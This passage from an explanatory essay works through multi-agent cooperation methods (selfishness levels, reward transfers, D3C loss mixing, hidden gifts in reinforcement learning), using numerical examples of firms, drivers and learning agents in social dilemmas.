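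4 + [2² / (2² + 4²)] · (estimate − 4) = 4 + 0.2 · (estimate − 4)

If the estimate is 9, firm 1 should assume a harm of 5. If the estimate is 0, it should still assume a harm of 3.2, and so make 6.8 units. A firm that only multiplied the estimate by a weight would assume it did no harm when the estimate was 0, and would make 10 units.

The expected loss is 1.6 with this rule. It would be 2 if firm 1 ignored its estimate and always assumed a harm of 4, and about 4.4 if it multiplied the estimate by the best single weight, which shrinks it towards zero. Most of the improvement over the single weight therefore comes from knowing the usual harm. Shrinking towards zero is right only if an action of this kind is as likely to help the neighbour as to harm it. A designer whose agent treats an unmeasured side effect as zero has made that assumption, perhaps without noticing.

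### Harm that can't be undone

So far, firm 1 could correct a mistake in the next round. Suppose instead that an expansion would earn it an extra 10 a round for 100 rounds, but has a 10% chance of destroying a fishery worth 5,000. Expanding gains 1,000 and costs 500 on average, so a firm that compares only these averages will expand, expecting to raise the total by 500. If it first spends one round finding out whether the fishery is at risk, it gives up that round's 10 but expands only if the fishery is safe. This raises the total by 0.9 × 990 = 891 on average.

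If the pollution did the same damage gradually, at 50 a round, and the damage ended when firm 1 cut back, firm 1 would do slightly better by expanding at once and watching what happened, which is worth 896. Irreversible harm therefore justifies more caution than its average size suggests, but only while waiting can bring new information. Otherwise, firm 1 should go by the averages.

### The least concern that is enough

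An agent doesn't always need full concern for its neighbours to do what is best for everyone. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, work out how little will do. They change each player's payoff pᵢ to

pᵢ + α · SW

where SW is social welfare. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which the highest possible total is an equilibrium, so that no player gains by changing only its own choice.

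The first example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. When the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 1 + 2α and defecting is worth 2 + α. Cooperation is at least as good once α reaches 1, so the selfishness level is 1.

This α differs from the weight w because SW includes the player's own payoff. A player counts its own payoff 1 + α times and the other's α times, so w = α/(1 + α), which is 0.5 in this game. The same number follows directly from the payoffs, since a player who defects gains 1 and makes the other lose 2.

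For larger games, Apt and Schäfer divide a player's gain from leaving the best joint outcome by the resulting loss of welfare. They call this ratio the appeal factor. The selfishness level is the highest appeal factor among all the tempting deviations. (If a game has several best outcomes, the one with the lowest such maximum counts.)

Adding players can lower or raise the level. If cooperating costs a player c and gives every other player b, the level with n players is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With c = 1 and b = 2, as in the example, five players need an α of only 1/7, or a weight of 1/8, because each act of cooperation now helps four others. But in a public goods game, where a central pot doubles all contributions and divides them equally, the necessary weight rises from 0.375 with five players to 0.495 with a hundred, because each player gets back less of its own contribution while the total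 benefit from that contribution stays the same.

Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the level. A weight therefore avoids the weakness of MATE's fixed tokens, which worked only when they matched the scale of the rewards.

On the river, no finite α is enough. If firm 1 makes 6.1 units instead of 6, it gains 0.395 while total welfare falls by only 0.005, a ratio of 79, and smaller steps raise the ratio without limit. An infinite selfishness level corresponds to a weight of exactly 1. Apt and Schäfer also find infinite levels for the tragedy of the commons and for Cournot competition, where rival firms choose how much to produce, and they conclude that cooperation can't be achieved in this way. That is too pessimistic for the river, where a weight of 0.5 brings the total to 66 out of 68. The selfishness level measures what it takes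 to reach the exact optimum, and getting close may take much less.

It also assumes that players know one another's payoffs. If an agent can only estimate its neighbour's loss, the weight it gives that loss is multiplied by its trust in the estimate. In the two-player dilemma, an agent that gives its neighbour a weight of 0.7 and also multiplies its noisy estimate by 0.7 counts only 0.49 of the loss on average. Cooperation requires 0.5, so the agent will defect when its estimate is correct.

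### Exchanging shares of the reward

Adding a fraction of social welfare to everyone's payoff creates extra reward, which a designer can do in a simulation but two firms can't. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) therefore studies agents that commit to passing on fixed proportions of their future rewards. It proves that a large enough transfer from all agents always resolves a social dilemma, and it determines the smallest proportion that does so. It also gives a method for finding the smallest transfers when each agent may promise a different share to each of the others.

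In Apt and Schäfer's dilemma, suppose each player gives the other a share t of its payoff, including any loss. Mutual cooperation still earns each player 1. A lone defector keeps 2(1 − t) and receives t times its victim's −1, for a total of 2 − 3t. Defecting stops being worthwhile when t reaches one third, so each player can keep two thirds of its own payoff. Each player then gives the other's payoff half as much weight as its own, which is again a weight of 0.5. In the five-player version, each player can still keep two thirds and gives a twelfth to each of the others. The weight on each neighbour falls as the group grows, but the total share each player must give away stays the same.

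Profit sharing changes an agent's behaviour through the share it receives. If firm 1 promised firm 2 half its profit and got nothing in return, it would still make 10 units, because half of its profit is highest at the same output as all of it. It cuts back to 6 units only if its share of firm 2's profit is as large as the share it keeps of its own, as when the firms swap half their profits. Each firm then ends up with a profit of 34.

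Firm 1 wouldn't agree to this swap if it had the right to pollute, because it earns 50 without a deal. Firm 2 would also have to pay it at least 16, which would leave Firm 2 with at most 18, the same as under bargaining. The contract is easier to reach in a symmetric dilemma, where the same swap makes both sides better off.

### Agents that learn how to mix their losses

Calculating these shares in advance requires knowing the whole game. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) lets agents find them while they learn, with the aim of reducing the price of anarchy, which is the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. A value of 1 means that selfish behaviour adds no loss.

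Each agent chooses how to divide its own loss among itself and the others. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the total loss stays the same. In an example from the paper, agent 1 bears 90% of its own loss, 30% of agent 2's and 50% of agent 3's. Agent 2 chose the 30% and agent 3 chose the 50%. A neighbour therefore decides how much of its loss an agent takes on, and the agent can't raise that share itself.

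The price of anarchy is too hard to compute for most games, so Gemp and colleagues derive an upper limit for the small region that the agents are currently moving through. In the version they use, each agent tries to reduce

max(0, dfᵢ/dt + ε)

where fᵢ is the agent's loss after mixing, dfᵢ/dt is the rate at which it is changing, and ε is a small constant. Roughly, an agent keeps its mixture while its loss is falling and changes it when its loss rises. Gemp and colleagues relate this to win-stay, lose-shift, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

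When agents learn by trial and error, they can't calculate the effect of a new mixture, so they test it:

1. The agent changes its shares slightly at random. It starts with 99% of its own loss and divides the other 1% among its neighbours.
2. It keeps the changed shares for a random number of training steps.
3. If its loss rose over that time, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves the old shares as they were.
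4. It starts the next trial.

The clearest result comes from a traffic network with four drivers. Each driver can take one of two routes, and each route combines a road that always takes 45 minutes with one that takes 10 minutes per driver on it. With two drivers on each route, everyone needs 65 minutes. Then a shortcut that takes no time opens between the two congestible roads. Using it is always faster for the individual, so all four drivers do, and everyone needs 80 minutes, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Selfish learners settled at 80 minutes, while learners that could mix their losses came close to 65 on average. They also had shorter average commutes in 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same problem.

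When all four drivers in the network avoid the shortcut, the first to take it saves 15 minutes but delays the other three by a total of 20. A driver will therefore stay off the shortcut only if they weigh the others' delays at least 0.75 times as much as their own, a higher weight than is needed in Apt and Schäfer's dilemma.

Gemp and colleagues also tested a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, where the mixing agents reached the lowest possible total loss in 1,000 runs, but selfish learners did only a ninth worse. A longer version of the paper, *D3C* (2020), adds a variant and reports its price of anarchy as 10. But the formula for the selfish players' loss leaves out a square, and including it makes the price of anarchy 10/9 in this variant too.

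In three games with ordinary reinforcement learning, mixing raised the total reward above that of selfish learners. In the coin game that Altmann and colleagues also used, the mixing agents came close to the best total. In Cleanup, a team trained directly on the total always ended up with three agents that ate apples and two that only cleaned. The agents that learned their own mixtures took turns, and all five earned something.

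The method adapts the weights to the game, but this takes time and can be erratic. In the coin game, agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins, and then learned to cooperate again. Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that mixing losses preserves their total. They cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem as the reason no mechanism can also guarantee efficiency, voluntary participation and an equilibrium all at once.

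A designer can also change the weights on a fixed schedule. Gemp and colleagues describe how this was done for OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. At first, an agent's own reward had a weight of 76% and each teammate's had 6%. By the end, each of the five rewards had a weight of 20%. Raising teammates' weights over time makes sense if their rewards are mostly noise at first, because the best weight for a signal rises as the signal becomes more reliable.

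Changing the weights can also succeed where methods such as LOLA, which anticipate how a neighbour will learn, fail. In a small game from the longer paper, each of two players chooses an effort x and has a loss of

x² + 1 / (y² + κ)

where y is the other player's effort and κ is a small constant. Effort costs the player that makes it and helps only the other. If κ is 0.1, selfish players make no effort and lose 10 each, while the best joint choice would cost each of them only 1.9. Knowing how the other player will learn is no use, because a player's best effort is zero whatever the other does. With a weight of only 0.25 on the other's loss, both losses would fall to 2.4.

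### Help that nobody sees

All these methods need some signal about the neighbour, even a noisy one. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studies a task without any such signal. Two agents move around a small grid, and each has a locked door. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get another 1.0 when both doors are open. There is only one key, so the first agent to open its door has to drop the key for the other to find.

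Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so it usually doesn't see the other drop the key. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether the key was there from the start. Malenfant and Richards call the dropped key a hidden gift, like a parking space that a neighbour leaves free while you are away.

Even a selfish agent should drop the key after opening its door, so more concern for the neighbour wouldn't solve this problem. The agent has no further use for the key, and it gets another 1.0 if its partner picks the key up, carries it to the right door and opens the door. But the partner must already have learned to do this. If an untrained partner manages it in 3% of episodes, dropping the key adds only 0.03 to the agent's average reward, which is easy to miss. An agent that drops the key too early also loses its own 0.5.

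Malenfant and Richards trained nine kinds of learners for 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel environments, and repeated this with ten random starting points. All nine opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Several were designed for credit assignment in teams, including QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team, and the counterfactual method COMA. Under most of these team methods, agents stopped dropping the key altogether and often failed to open even their own doors. The learners that did open their own doors then tended to keep the key.

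Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help, but telling them their previous action helped one method, a plain policy gradient learner that trains each agent separately. An agent with this information and a memory can connect a reward with having dropped the key earlier. The plain learners then opened both doors far more often than random agents, though their success varied greatly. The team methods COMA, QMIX and MAPPO still failed.

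Malenfant and Richards add a correction to the policy gradient to make learning more stable. Ordinary learning treats the chance of earning the shared reward as fixed, although it changes as the partner learns. The correction uses the partner's policy to estimate this change. A simpler version, called self-correction, uses the agent's own policy instead, because both agents have the same task and should end up with similar policies.

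In the final version of Malenfant and Richards' paper (2026), agents with self-correction had the most stable success rate over 26,000 episodes. Two variants of LOLA ended with a similar typical success rate but were less stable along the way. Rewarding agents for varying their choices did little to reduce the instability.

The experiments support the correction better than its derivation does. The 2025 version replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, one of which is always zero, so the formula would imply that agents learn nothing from the shared reward. The 2026 version uses a different derivation but still assumes, without showing it, that two linked quantities are independent. The correction also requires the designer to know which part of the reward is shared. The main tests involve only two agents with identical tasks.

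Malenfant and Richards suggest that agents able to communicate could agree on such gifts beforehand. A message might also reveal the gift afterwards. Without an agreement or a message, an agent can't distinguish a partner that left it the key from one that has never helped, so it has no basis for returning the favour or withholding help from a freeloader.

### A considerate learner with a selfish neighbour

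A learner that gives its neighbour's loss a high weight can end up with very little. In the earlier example of two agents that get in each other's way, each earns 10q − q²/2 minus half the product of both agents' activity. Suppose one agent counts the harm it does with a weight of w while the other looks only at its own reward. Once both have settled, they earn:

| Weight w | Considerate agent | Selfish agent | Total |
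|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

With a weight of 1, the considerate agent stops all activity and leaves everything to its neighbour. Social welfare reaches its maximum. This result may satisfy a city that owns both agents, but it won't satisfy two separate owners.

An owner free to choose any weight would do best against a selfish neighbour by choosing −1. Its agent would count the neighbour's loss as a gain, hold its activity at 10 and earn 25. If both owners chose −1, both agents would play 10 and earn nothing. Gemp and colleagues rule out negative weights by allowing only positive shares, but an owner can still stay outside the scheme.

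One response is to give weight to a neighbour's loss only if the neighbour does the same. An agent that follows this rule uses a weight of 1 with a similar neighbour and earns 25, if the two divide the activity equally. With a selfish neighbour it uses a weight of 0 and earns 22.2. The mixing agents in the coin game behaved a little like this. When cooperation broke down for a while, both shifted weight back to their own rewards.

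The longer version of *D3C* proves that cooperators can do better than defectors in a mixed group. In its prisoner's dilemma, every player decides separately how to treat each of the others. The agents that mix their losses cooperate with one another and defect against the rest. With five of each, a cooperator's loss is 8.2 and a defector's is more than 9, the loss everyone would have if nobody cooperated. This requires at least two cooperators, because one alone has nobody to cooperate with.

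This is encouraging, but it depends on agents being able to direct their cooperation at particular players. A fisherman who leaves fish in the lake leaves them for everyone, including the member who takes too much. Similarly, an agent that cleans the aquifer in Cleanup helps every player. Conditional concern also requires reliable information about what the neighbour did. If an agent mistakes bad luck for selfishness and withdraws its concern, a neighbour that follows the same rule will withdraw its own, and both will fall from 25 to 22.2.

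A binding exchange of rewards protects the considerate agent without requiring it to judge its neighbour's behaviour, because neither side gives up any reward until both have agreed. A limit on how much of its own reward an agent may give up, like the slack in the robots' task-first ordering, also protects the agent and doesn't need the neighbour's consent, but it restricts how much the agent can help neighbours that deserve it.

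Distrusting noisy estimates also gives some protection against exaggerated claims. Suppose firm 2 on the river claims to lose 8 per unit instead of 4. If firm 1 believes this and gives it full weight, it makes only 2 units. Firm 2's profit rises from 26 to 42, and total welfare falls from 68 to 60. If firm 1 knows that such harms average 4 and moves its estimate only a fifth of the way from there towards the claim, it assumes a harm of 4.8 and makes 5.2 units, and total welfare falls by only 0.3. To push firm 1 down to 2 units, firm 2 would have to claim a loss of 24 per unit, which is so implausible that firm 1 would have good reason to check it.
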